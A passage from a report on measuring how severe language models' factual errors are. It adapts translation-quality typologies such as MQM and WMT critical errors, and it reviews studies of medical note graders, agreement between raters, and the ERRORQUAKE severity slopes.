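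The attention checks, in which the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words to see whether annotators noticed, support the same conclusion. ESA annotators marked only 56% of these planted errors, but they gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original 86% of the time. People often notice that a passage is bad without marking what is wrong with it, so a score calculated from their marks leaves out what they noticed.

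Overall scores are still far from stable. When the same annotators rescored the same segments two months later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.40. That is better than the 0.19 for MQM, but too low to rely on a single person's score for a single segment.

The WMT competitions still use ESA. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) report human evaluation results from the 2026 general translation task in ESA points. Some of their own machine-made translations scored up to 17 points below the strongest systems. They also show why the scores are hard to compare between languages. The 2025 translations that human annotators rated best averaged 98.9 for English into Chinese but 83.4 for English into Icelandic. The scores alone don't show whether the Icelandic translations were worse or the Icelandic annotators were stricter.

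MQM is also still in use. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes both methods as de facto gold standards at WMT. It also uses a newer method, RATE, which has five severity levels and goes back to calculating an overall score from the marked errors.

ESA is much less useful to someone who wants a score that reflects harm. Each annotator decides privately how much a serious error counts, so readers can't tell whether a score of 35 was caused by a dangerous mistake or several clumsy sentences. Researchers can recalculate scores from the marked errors with other weights, but only for the two severity levels that annotators used. ESA has no critical level and no error types, so a wrong dose and a badly mistranslated joke can both appear in the data as major errors.

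## Which parts of a translation typology fit factual errors?

The accuracy branch of MQM fits best. Its main error types are mistranslation, addition and omission, which correspond to a distorted fact, an unsupported claim and a missing fact. Most of the other branches, such as style and layout, don't affect whether a claim is true. But accuracy in MQM means agreement with a source text, and many questions people ask a chatbot have no source text.

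### Matching the categories

Hospital discharge summaries are a good test of whether a translation typology fits factual errors, because a summary has to agree with the patient's records much as a translation has to agree with the original. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) lists seven kinds of error that language models can make in these summaries. The first two examples in the table come from that paper, and the others are invented.

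| MQM error type | Factual equivalent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Distorted fact | Aspirin 81 mg becomes aspirin 325 mg |
| Addition | Unsupported claim | The summary mentions an appendectomy that isn't in the records |
| Omission | Missing fact that changes the meaning | The summary leaves out a penicillin allergy |
| Over-translation | Claim more exact than the evidence | "Last spring" becomes "14 April" |
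| Under-translation | Claim too vague to use | The name of a drug becomes "heart medication" |

Mistranslation has the most useful subtypes. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues, 2018), a draft catalogue, has separate types for wrong numbers, dates, names and units. Another type covers translations that sound plausible but misstate how the parts of a technical system are related. Transius, the Geneva research centre behind LETRINT, has a shorter list for accuracy that a fact-checker could use almost unchanged: unjustified omission, unjustified addition, opposite meaning, and incorrect data such as figures, dates and names.

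Spelling, style, layout and local date formats can be left out when classifying factual errors, but three types from the fluency branch are worth keeping. If an answer contradicts itself, at least one of its claims must be false. A link to a page that doesn't exist may be an invented citation. If a passage is unintelligible, nobody can tell what claims it contains.

Dropping the other error types removes the misplaced commas that outweighed a wrong dose in section five, but 26 wrong publication dates would still outweigh the wrong dose.

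Omissions are hard to score even when there is a source to compare against. If a summary leaves out an allergy, there is no claim to check, so scoring claims one by one misses the error. Yet omissions are common. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-written clinical summaries that reported a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Evaluators who want to count omissions also have to start from the facts in the records and check whether each important one appears in the summary.

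### Questions with no source text

MQM has only a small category for statements that are false about the world. Lommel and colleagues' catalogue calls it *verity*, and gives the example of a text that says a car model has a feature it lacks. W3C's glossary lists factual errors alongside legal requirements and cultural references, and doesn't divide them further. This makes sense for translators, who aren't usually responsible for the facts in the original. For a chatbot, it means that MQM's detailed error types apply to answers based on a document, while every false answer to an open question falls into a single category.

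Open questions are also harder to mark than translations, because facts change and experts disagree about some of them, while a translator's source text stays the same. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 Arabic questions on Islam, history, science and geography, with a language model's answers and experts' annotations. One question asks which city was the Arab Capital of Culture for 2024. The answer is Tripoli in Lebanon, which was due to hold the title in 2023 until the country's economic crisis delayed it. A model that had learned the original schedule would put Tripoli in the wrong year without having misread anything.

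Bekhouche and colleagues revised or removed any question with more than one defensible answer. This is reasonable for a test set, because annotators need something to mark against. But users also ask disputed questions, and a typology developed on questions with one right answer has no category for presenting one side of a dispute as settled.

*Source-based errors*, which contradict or go beyond a given document, also require less knowledge to detect than *open-world errors*, which are false whatever document the model had. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to find both kinds, using about 90,000 examples, most of which contained an error that GPT-4o had planted. Their main detector put 83% of test answers in the right category, including "no hallucination". It did much worse on misremembered and misinterpreted facts (F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.27), often accepting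 them as correct. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its lack of background knowledge. The detector was a small model with no web access, so a current model that can search the web should do much better. But it would still have to find the right answer first, whereas a source-based check is given the evidence.

An omission is hard to define without a source text. Lommel and colleagues' catalogue has two types for missing content. *Omission* means that the translation lacks something in the original, and *completeness* means that the original itself lacks something readers need, such as a step in a repair procedure. Only completeness applies to an open question, and it depends on what the reader needs. A two-sentence answer to "What is aspirin?" leaves out almost everything known about aspirin, most of which readers don't need. But for someone who takes blood thinners, a missing warning about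 bleeding could be the most serious error in the answer. Evaluators could list the essential facts for each question before they see any answers, which would also help graders that miss omissions because nothing in the text prompts them to look.

The typologies for language models differ in how they treat omissions and unsupported content. Xu and colleagues count omissions only in tasks that require a complete account of the input, although their definition of a misinterpreted fact includes leaving out key details. They count unsupported content only in tasks where the model must stick to the input, since answers to open questions are expected to add information. Bekhouche and colleagues report 22 narrow error types and define 21 of them in a table. None of the 21 is for omissions.

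### One false premise, eleven wrong claims

Suppose a user asks about a drug, and the model confuses it with another that has a similar name. It then makes ten claims about dose, timing and side effects, all true of the other drug. If the mix-up and each claim count as major errors, a typical scheme deducts 5 points for the mix-up and 50 for the ten claims that follow from it. A second model that makes 11 unrelated major errors loses the same 55 points.

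Translation evaluators' rule for repeated errors doesn't cover the ten claims about the drug, because they all have different wording. W3C's glossary applies the reduced count only to errors with the same wording and type, such as a technical term that a translator gets wrong 20 times. Bekhouche and colleagues tell annotators to mark independent errors separately, but their list of difficult cases has no rule for errors that follow from one another. In one of their examples, an answer names Moses instead of Noah as the prophet who built ships and cites the wrong verses of the Qur'an, and it isn't obvious whether this is one mistake or several.

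Besides a type and a severity level, the MQM glossary has a label for an error's *root cause*, the earliest cause in the chain that produced it, which evaluators could adapt. An evaluator could give all 11 drug claims the same root cause and report the number of root causes next to the number of errors. A developer deciding what to fix would care more about the number of root causes, because correcting one confusion removes all 11 errors. A score meant to reflect harm should be based on the claims themselves, because a wrong dose and a false assurance that the drug is safe with alcohol can each hurt the patient, even if both come from the same confusion.

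Dependence also makes error rates less certain than they look. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, and asked them questions a reporter might ask. Their percentages imply about 36 errors in 40 answers. If the errors had fallen at random, about 24 answers would have contained at least one, but only 12 did. Some of this clustering comes from differences between the tools and the questions, so it doesn't prove that one error led to the next. Whatever the cause, a hundred claims from a few answers give less information about a model than a hundred claims from separate answers, and a margin of error that treats every claim as independent will be too narrow.

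### Hedging and declining

A translator has to translate a sentence even when unsure of its meaning, while a model can write "the dose is probably 50 mg" or decline to answer. MQM has no type for either. If the correct dose is 5 mg, the hedged claim is still wrong, but the word "probably" may lead the reader to check it. A typology for facts could label how certain an answer sounds separately from whether it is true. A refusal contains no false claim to classify, so comparing it with a wrong answer means comparing the harm each does.

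Models also make the opposite mistake and remove doubt that was in the source. In Hagar and colleagues' test, models stated a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing, as fact and presented concerns quoted in a news article as their own assertions. Under MQM, the missing "the senator said" could count as an omission. Hagar and colleagues used an existing list of hallucination types with categories for things like wrong numbers and dates, but almost all the errors they found ended up under "miscellaneous" because the models rarely invented a name or number.

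### Type and severity

In MQM, type and severity are separate labels, so an error of any type can have any severity. A dropped "not" can be minor in a joke and critical in a dosage instruction. Few error typologies for language models separate the two.

| Typology | Error types | Severity levels | Are type and severity separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | More than 100 | 4 | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues (*HAD*) | 11 | None | Type only |
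| Bekhouche and colleagues (*HalluTruthQA-4K*) | 5 broad, 22 narrow | None | Type only |
| Hagar and colleagues | An existing list, mostly "miscellaneous" | 3 (mild, moderate, alarming) | On paper, but the levels describe kinds of distortion |
| Ye and colleagues (*CuraView*) | 7 | 4 grades of evidence | The grades treat contradiction as danger |

Xu and colleagues' 11 types cover more than factual errors. Besides contradictions, unsupported claims and invented entities, they include answers that use the wrong format, perform the wrong task or repeat themselves. The last three can be serious failures, but an answer can have any of them without making a false claim.

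Bekhouche and colleagues' types are closer to MQM's subtypes of mistranslation, with separate entries for wrong names, dates, numbers, places, roles, events, causes and definitions. They show where a model goes wrong. In science, 93% of the errors contradicted a known fact, while in Islamic knowledge 61% were problems of evidence, such as a claim credited to the wrong source. But the types don't indicate severity. One answer gave verse 29 instead of verse 77, which counts as a numeric error, but so would recommending ten times the correct dose of a drug. Because experts marked each of the 2,419 errors separately, someone could grade the severity of each one without changing the types.

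The experts and the reviewers who checked their annotations agreed well on error types, with a kappa of 0.86 for broad types and 0.80 for narrow ones. However, the reviewers could already see the experts' labels, which tends to raise agreement.

Hagar and colleagues did grade severity, rating half of the errors they found as moderate and 14% as alarming. A mild error adds questionable, superficial details to correct information. A moderate error is clearly false but seems plausible, and an alarming one fundamentally distorts the content or is completely made up. These definitions are based on how far a statement strays from the source and leave out the consequences for anyone who believes it. A dose of 50 mg instead of 5 is false but plausible, so it would count as moderate, while a completely invented anecdote would count as alarming. The grades also come from one annotator, so we can't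 tell whether a second would have agreed.

Ye and colleagues mix severity with evidence. Their lowest grade, E1, is for statements that the patient's records explicitly support, and E2 is for indirect support. E3 is for statements with no support, and E4, which they call the most critical safety level, is for statements that contradict the records. But the formula for assigning grades doesn't account for harm. If a summary gives the admission date as last week instead of yesterday, it contradicts the records and gets E4. The invented appendectomy gets E3, because records rarely list operations that a patient hasn't had. Yet the invented appendectomy is probably more dangerous than the wrong date, because a doctor who believes that the patient's appendix is gone may rule out appendicitis. The grades are useful for showing how sure a checker can be that a statement is wrong, but an evaluator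 would need a second grade for the harm it could cause.

### The critical errors of WMT 2021

In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker after a machine translation changed his social media post from "good morning" in Arabic to "attack them" in Hebrew. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, cite this case to show why some translation errors need separate attention. The 2021 WMT competition included a task on such errors, in which systems had to predict whether a translated sentence contained a *critical error*, and lesser errors did not count.

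The organisers defined a critical error by a short list of changes in meaning:

- toxicity, such as an insult or a threat that appears or disappears
- health or safety risks
- names of people, organisations or places
- negation or sentiment
- numbers, times, units or dates

A translation can make each change by distorting something, inventing something or leaving something out. MQM's accuracy types match factual errors in these same three ways. The list also covers what the error is about, which often matters more for the reader.

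A dropped negation in a medical record shows why the WMT list suits factual errors. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, "no history of diabetes" becomes "history of diabetes". If this is the only error in a summary with 50 claims, the plain error rate is 2%, the same as if a misspelt street name had made an address wrong. But a doctor who reads that the patient has had diabetes may change their treatment. The error belongs on the WMT list because it removes a negation and concerns the patient's health, so an evaluator doesn't need to measure how far the claim is from the truth or decide how many wrong dates it equals. The check works equally well when both texts are in English. Lommel and colleagues give a very similar example of a mistranslation, in which a warning not to give more than 200 mg of a medicine loses its "not".

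This simple list mixes type with severity. The health category is defined by consequences, but the category for names covers any name that is deleted or wrong, whether it belongs to a drug or a baseball player. Dropping the "not" from "He did not enjoy the film" is also an error that hurts no one. In their follow-up study, Al Sharou and Specia told annotators to mark only errors with catastrophic consequences. This excludes trivial names but requires annotators to judge severity, which the list seemed to avoid.

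Three professional translators labelled each translation for the 2021 task, and their agreement was low. Al Sharou and Specia added categories for wrong instructions and for other critical changes, then had three translators per language label 100 sentences in Chinese, Italian and Arabic. Average agreement on whether a sentence contained a critical error was much higher, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.83. Al Sharou and Specia suspect that their choice of sentences raised agreement, and two of the Chinese annotators may have worked together.

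Both studies are weak tests for medicine because their sentences came from comments on Wikipedia. The agreement figures imply that no annotator in the follow-up used the health and safety label more than once. The label for numbers and dates was just as rare, so the two categories that would cover a wrong dose are almost untested.

Automatic detection of these errors is also uneven. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated manuals for farm machinery, reports that the best system in the 2021 English–German task reached a correlation of 0.55 with the human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested language models, and the best result on the 2021 data was 0.51, from a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task. The same model reached 0.94 on *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a newer collection that combines planted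 errors with manual checks.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so current AI can do better than 0.51. But ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two collections. Chopra and colleagues point out that the 2021 data contain subtler changes in meaning and the newer examples are less ambiguous. Where the human annotators disagreed about what is critical, even a perfect detector would often seem wrong. Planted errors have clearer labels because someone put them there on purpose. They are useful for checking whether a grader notices a missing "not", but they can't show how well it recognises the less obvious errors that models make on their own.

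## Do people and models agree on how severe a factual error is?

People and models agree fairly well on severity when a written rule defines it, and poorly when there is no rule. Even with a rule, language models overlook many serious errors because those errors are omissions from the text. A severity weight multiplies the grade an error receives, so the score is unreliable if the grades are.

### A woman, a boy and a purple shirt

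Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, compared how people and models judged the same deliberate errors. They started with correct Chinese descriptions of photographs, such as one of a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis. They then changed a single character to turn the man into a woman or a boy, the shirt into a coat, or yellow into purple. Twenty-five university students, who weren't told about the errors, rated the quality of each description from 0 to 100, so a lower rating meant a worse error. The students judged some descriptions against the photograph and others against the correct text.

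The students found gender errors worst, followed by colour errors. When they could see the photograph, they gave descriptions with the wrong gender an average of about 25 points, those with the wrong colour about 33, and those with the wrong age or garment about 53.

The researchers gave the same task to four models. The table compares ratings for the other errors with ratings for a wrong age when the rater saw only text.

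| Rater | Wrong gender | Wrong colour | Wrong garment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 points lower | 12 lower | 8 higher |
| GPT-4o | 8 lower | 1 higher | 9 higher |
| Doubao | 22 lower | 4 lower | 3 higher |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 lower | 1 higher | 8 higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 lower | 4 higher | 11 higher |

Like people, all four models rated gender errors as the most severe. But GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models rated colour errors as no worse than age errors. ByteDance's Doubao ranked the errors in the same order as people, but only its ratings for gender errors clearly stood out from the rest. DeepSeek-R1 reasons step by step before answering, but its ratings were no closer to people's than DeepSeek-V3's.

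Three of the four graders were too lenient on colour errors, but a developer who checked only the correlation, the usual summary statistic, would miss this. In the text-only task, each model's ratings had a correlation of between 0.72 and 0.78 with people's, which looks respectable.

Sun and colleagues suggest that people are sensitive to colour because the brain processes it separately from other properties, but their experiment didn't test this. The researchers also gave the models different instructions for text, where they told them to consider closeness of meaning and coverage, than for photographs, where they asked only for an overall judgement. This may be one reason GPT-4o's ratings were about 30 points higher for text. It can't explain the leniency on colour, because GPT-4o also rated colour and age errors about the same when given the photographs.

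People don't have one fixed ranking either. In a 2020 experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, online participants ranked colour errors as the most severe, followed by errors in gender, garment and age. Both experiments measured how wrong descriptions seemed to people who had no use for them. In an appeal for a missing child, the wrong age might be the worst of the four errors.

### Agreement beyond chance

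Severity grades in medicine have clearer consequences, but studies use several statistics to report how well graders agree on them. *Kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that raters reach, calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The *intraclass correlation*, used for numerical ratings, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items, so it falls when raters score the same item differently.

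Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, show why the correction for chance matters. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they study AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They had two models grade 171 details that a scribe could get wrong, without a rule for choosing grades. The models agreed on 66% of the details, but would have agreed on about 59% by chance, given how often each used each grade. Their agreement was therefore only about 7 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 41, for a kappa of 0.18. Most of the disagreement ran in one direction. One model gave the highest grade to 37 of the 52 details that the other put in the middle category.

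### Would the next clinician act differently?

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rule with three grades: critical, supporting and peripheral. It tells graders to judge what an error in the note would lead to, "not the drama of the topic". They ask these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. Would a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
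2. Does the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, even if today's treatment stays the same? If so, it is critical.
3. Does the error materially weaken the note as a clinical record? If so, it is supporting.

Anything that is neither critical nor supporting is peripheral. A grader torn between two grades picks the lower one. In the rule's examples, a missing drug allergy is critical, a missing detail about when a symptom began is supporting if the treatment doesn't depend on it, and missing small talk is peripheral.

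Two models from different developers applied the rule to 683 details and reached a kappa of 0.66. The rule probably accounts for much of the rise from 0.18, but not all of it, because the models and the details had also changed. On a harder set, closer in design to the first test, kappa under the rule was 0.50 to 0.56. The rule also made the grades harsher. One developer's models graded 51% of a set of details as critical without the rule and 64% with it.

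The study's lead author, a physician, graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. He matched 14 of them and was one grade away on the other six, for a kappa of 0.63 with partial credit for near misses. Four of the six disagreements involved the most heavily weighted grade. The models called seven facts critical, and he moved four of those down to supporting. With a weight of 25 for critical and 5 for supporting, the seven facts would add 175 points under the models' grades and 95 under his.

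A second check gives weaker evidence of agreement than its 78% match rate suggests. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to errors in 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The physician author and an independent clinician graded 32 of these errors between them and matched the rule-based grade on 25. But 77% of all the graded errors were critical, so someone who answered "critical" every time would probably have done about as well. The two clinicians also graded different errors, so the study doesn't measure how well people agree with each other under the rule.

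Some kinds of error are much easier to grade consistently than others. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports how well three model graders agreed on 1,200 medical answers, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha for severity was 0.71 for doses and 0.66 for the urgency of a problem, where graders can rely on particular words in the answer. It was only 0.31 for overconfident statements and 0.19 for high-alert medication, meaning drugs that are especially dangerous when misused. A single average over all categories would hide how unreliable the grades are for some of the most dangerous errors.

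(The number of grades matters too: two model graders in *ERRORQUAKE*, which has nine levels, reached a weighted kappa of only 0.29.)

### The allergy that isn't there

A grader has to detect an error before it can rate its severity. To test detection, Fox and colleagues built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in another 202 it contained something added or altered. They measured how often a model grader scored the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

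They tested eight versions of the grader. Some checked only whether the consultation supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. Some answered yes or no and others gave a score, and each version ran either once or eight times. On added or altered content, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions they scored between 0.50 and 0.63, so the worst was no better than chance. The best version scored slightly higher on critical omissions, at 0.68.

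In practice, a grader sees one note and has no error-free copy to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best version flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the notes without errors, so it was useless for finding omissions. In a separate set of medical texts labelled by physicians, the same version caught 51% of the wrong statements and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones.

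These detection rates can matter more than the severity weights. If a critical error carries a 25-point penalty and the grader catches only 51% of wrong statements and 8% of omissions, the average penalty is about 13 points for a critical wrong statement and about 2 for a critical omission. A model that leaves out a penicillin allergy would then get a much smaller penalty, on average, than one that states the wrong allergy, even if evaluators gave both errors the same weight.

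Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the question, because "Is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. They got better results by having a model first list the facts in the consultation and then check whether each one was in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and both struggled when another mention of the missing fact remained in the note.

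The eight original versions all used the same GPT model, and they answered without step-by-step reasoning to keep costs low enough for a working product. Two of them showed the same gap when the researchers switched to a Gemini model. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

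### "Too minor to matter"

Experts also disagree about whether an error exists. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Annotators checked the answers section by section, and GPT-5 looked for errors they had missed. The researchers then sent 834 sections, nearly all disputed, to two groups of adjudicators. General practitioners judged the sections from their own knowledge, while fact-checkers who had passed a recruitment platform's skills test had to look for evidence in a trusted source.

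The physicians and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of judgements. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the physician saw an error and the fact-checker didn't. A version of kappa for comparing groups was only 0.18. Most of the sections were in the sample because earlier graders had disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary sections would probably be higher.

Chance-corrected figures also fall when nearly every item gets the same label. Two physicians reviewed each of 114 sections. Both found an error in 90, both found none in 2, and they disagreed on 22, so they agreed 81% of the time. But they chose "error" in 89% of their judgements, and at that rate they would agree about 80% of the time by chance, which gives an alpha of only 0.05. The sample has too few correct sections to show whether the physicians can tell correct sections from incorrect ones, so the low alpha doesn't mean they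 were guessing.

In one case, a fact-checker and a physician disagreed about a chatbot's claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The fact-checker found no support for the claim and took it to be a fabrication, while the physician saw no error.

Raters can also agree on the label while disagreeing about the facts. Another answer listed the typical calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis as 200 to 300% of the standard amount. The fact-checker found a hospital document with a lower figure for many teenagers with the disease, 30 to 50% more than others need. The physician thought that many children do need two or three times the usual amount. Both still marked the section as having a major error because it contained other mistakes, so their ratings count as agreement.

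The adjudicators graded an error as major if it would hinder the patient's actions or understanding, and as minor if it was "too minor to matter". For their main analysis, Cecil and Freedman merged the two grades into a single label for any error. This made it easier to compare adjudicators with the first annotators, but it discards much of the information needed to score severity. At first review, physicians marked 35% of sections as having a major error and 30% as having a minor one. The merged rate is 65%, and nearly half of those sections had errors that the physicians had said didn't matter.

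Merging major and minor errors into one label also makes agreement look higher than it would be on severity. If a physician calls an error major and a fact-checker calls it minor, they count as agreeing under the merged label. With separate labels for major, minor and no error, the two groups would have disagreed on at least the same 27% of judgements.

A grade for a whole answer loses information in a different way. In *MedVAL* (2025), 12 physicians graded the risk of machine-written medical texts from 1 to 4. Texts with grade 1 had 0.14 errors on average, and texts with grade 4 had 3.24. A text can therefore get a high risk grade for many errors or for one bad error, so evaluators can't use its grade as the severity of a single claim.

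### When to average and when not to

Some disagreement about severity comes from slips, missing information or vague instructions, and better procedures can reduce it. Other disagreement comes from values, such as how much risk a rater will accept to avoid alarming patients, and could remain even if raters shared all the facts.

Missing information explains some of the disagreement. After physicians in Cecil and Freedman's study read the earlier annotators' comments, a further 20% of judgements became "error". One physician had accepted a claim that ulcerative colitis causes greasy stools, then read a comment explaining why it usually doesn't and wrote "I was initially wrong". Other physicians may have changed some judgements because they deferred to a persuasive comment. Planting false comments, as Google's researchers planted false errors to test translation reviewers, would help to show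 how often this happens. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they can't distinguish simple mistakes from true disagreement with their data.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines why physicians disagree when they grade chatbot answers. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. When a question lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for a clear question. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher than usual. More complete test questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

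Differences in how strict the physicians were overall also explained little, accounting for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of the variation, 82%, was explained by neither the physician nor the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in physicians' judgements of particular cases, but it must also include the ordinary difference between good and bad answers, so it can't measure how much of the disagreement is about values.

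If raters disagree because of random slips, evaluators should average their ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which clinicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.43 with each other, and a panel of language models did about as well, at 0.47. If a single rating has a reliability of r, the average of k independent ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.43, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about 0.69, and the average of five about 0.79. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, so the average of GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models would still be too lenient on colour errors.

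A stricter rule can raise agreement too, but it may do so by making a value judgment for the raters. When an error's severity is in doubt, Fox and colleagues' rule gives it the lower grade, while J2450, the car industry's translation standard, counts it as serious. Raters could follow either rule perfectly, but the first risks understating danger and the second risks exaggerating it. A high kappa doesn't show which risk the users of a score would prefer.

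The instruction given to a model can greatly change the results. For the census of scribes, Fox and colleagues had a model review 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them when told to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction.

The census also shows that the same errors can seem trivial or serious depending on the question asked. The scribes sometimes turned "yesterday" into a specific calendar date. The models that verified the errors rated only 2 of 44 such dates important, while graders using the clinical rule rated 12 critical. The exact date may not matter to a doctor treating the patient today, but it might matter a great deal to a lawyer who later has to establish when the symptoms began.

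If raters disagree because they have different purposes like these, evaluators should report each group's scores separately. Suppose one scribe invents 10 dates and another leaves out 3 diagnoses, and everyone grades the missing diagnoses as major. If doctors grade the dates as minor, the first scribe has 10 penalty points and the second has 15. If lawyers grade the dates as major, the first has 50 and the second still has 15. Averaging the two groups gives 30 points against 15. The second scribe then looks clearly better, and the average hides that the doctors' grades favour the first.

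## Can two models with the same error rate differ in how bad their errors are?

Two models with the same error rate can differ in how bad their errors are, although the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In a test of 21 models, one gave three times as many answers with grave errors as another with almost the same error rate. If severity always rose and fell with the error rate, weighting errors by severity would be pointless, because it would rank models in the same order as a plain count.

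Two models with the same error rate can, in principle, differ in how bad their errors are. Models A and B in section one both get 10 claims in 100 wrong, but their errors differ in severity. *ERRORQUAKE*, from June 2026, is the most direct test of whether real models differ in this way.

### 21 models, 10,000 questions

The researchers asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions. A language model wrote the questions, which cover eight fields, including law, history and finance, at five levels of difficulty. Two model graders compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. If their scores were within 1 point, the final score was their average. Otherwise, another grader also scored the answer, and the final score was the median of the three.

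The scores apply to whole answers, not to single claims. An answer with the wrong year for a major event gets 2.0, one built around a wrong central claim gets 3.0, and one that is largely invented, such as an account of a court case that never happened, gets 4.0. Any answer that scores above 0 counts as an error, even if its only flaw is a trivial imprecision, so the models had error rates of 50 to 66%.

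### What the earthquake formula measures

To summarise how severe a model's errors are, the researchers borrowed a statistic called *b* from seismology. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, and their numbers fall at a fairly steady rate as magnitude rises. The Gutenberg–Richter law describes this with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of earthquakes, or errors, of size m or more, and a depends on the total number. Each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer if b is 1, but only about four times rarer if b is 0.6, so a smaller b means that a larger share of the errors is severe.

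The researchers estimated b from the average severity of all errors at or above a cut-off:

b = 0.434 / (average severity − cut-off + 0.25)

The 0.434 converts natural logarithms to base 10, and 0.25 is half of one step on the scale. On a subset of 4,000 questions, Mistral's Ministral-14B gave 73 answers that scored 2.5 or more: 56 at 2.5, 14 at 3.0 and 3 at 3.5. Their average score is 2.637, so with a cut-off of 2.5, b is 0.434 / (2.637 − 2.5 + 0.25) = 1.12.

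The researchers then looked for pairs of models whose error rates were within 5 percentage points of each other but whose slopes clearly differed, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals for b didn't overlap. Of the 210 possible pairs, 85 met both criteria using what they call human-consensus scores, and 31 did using the graders' scores. Going by the error rates in the main results table, only about 120 pairs are within 5 points, so the 31 pairs are about a quarter of those that could have qualified.

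The figure of 31 is safer. People rated only 519 answers in the validation study, too few to estimate 21 slopes. The human-consensus scores, however, cover 186,521 answers, and having three people spend a minute on each would have taken about 9,300 hours of work. The appendix the paper cites for these scores reports only results from the model graders.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 against Ministral-14B

The paper's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both have error rates of about 58.6% but have slopes (b) that differ by 0.47. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the smaller slope, so its errors should be more severe. These figures match the graders' scores on the 4,000-question subset. The researchers also published how often each model reached each severity level on that subset, and the table gives those rates for this pair and two other models.

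| Model | Error rate | b | Answers per 1,000 scoring 1.5 or more | 2.0 or more | 2.5 or more | 3.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 150 | 69 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 208 | 100 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.001 | 193 | 96 | 25 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 122 | 56 | 11 | 3.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than Ministral-14B at most of these levels and matched it at the rest. Their error rates are equal only if trivial errors count. With a threshold of 1.5, DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate would be 15% and Ministral-14B's would be 21%.

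The slopes are misleading because they describe different parts of the scale. A statistical procedure chose a separate cut-off for each model. In the main results table, which covers all 10,000 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's cut-off is 0.5, so its slope describes all 5,548 of its errors. Ministral-14B's cut-off is 2.5, so its slope describes only the worst 231 of its 5,700 errors.

Most of the difference disappears when both models have the same cut-off. Calculated from the published rates, the slopes for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B are 0.81 and 0.80 with a cut-off of 1.5, and 1.19 and 1.18 with a cut-off of 2.0. With a cut-off of 2.5 they are 0.93 and 1.12, but the gap is no larger than its standard error because so few answers score that high. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ministral-14B's slope is only 0.53, which would make it the model with the more severe errors.

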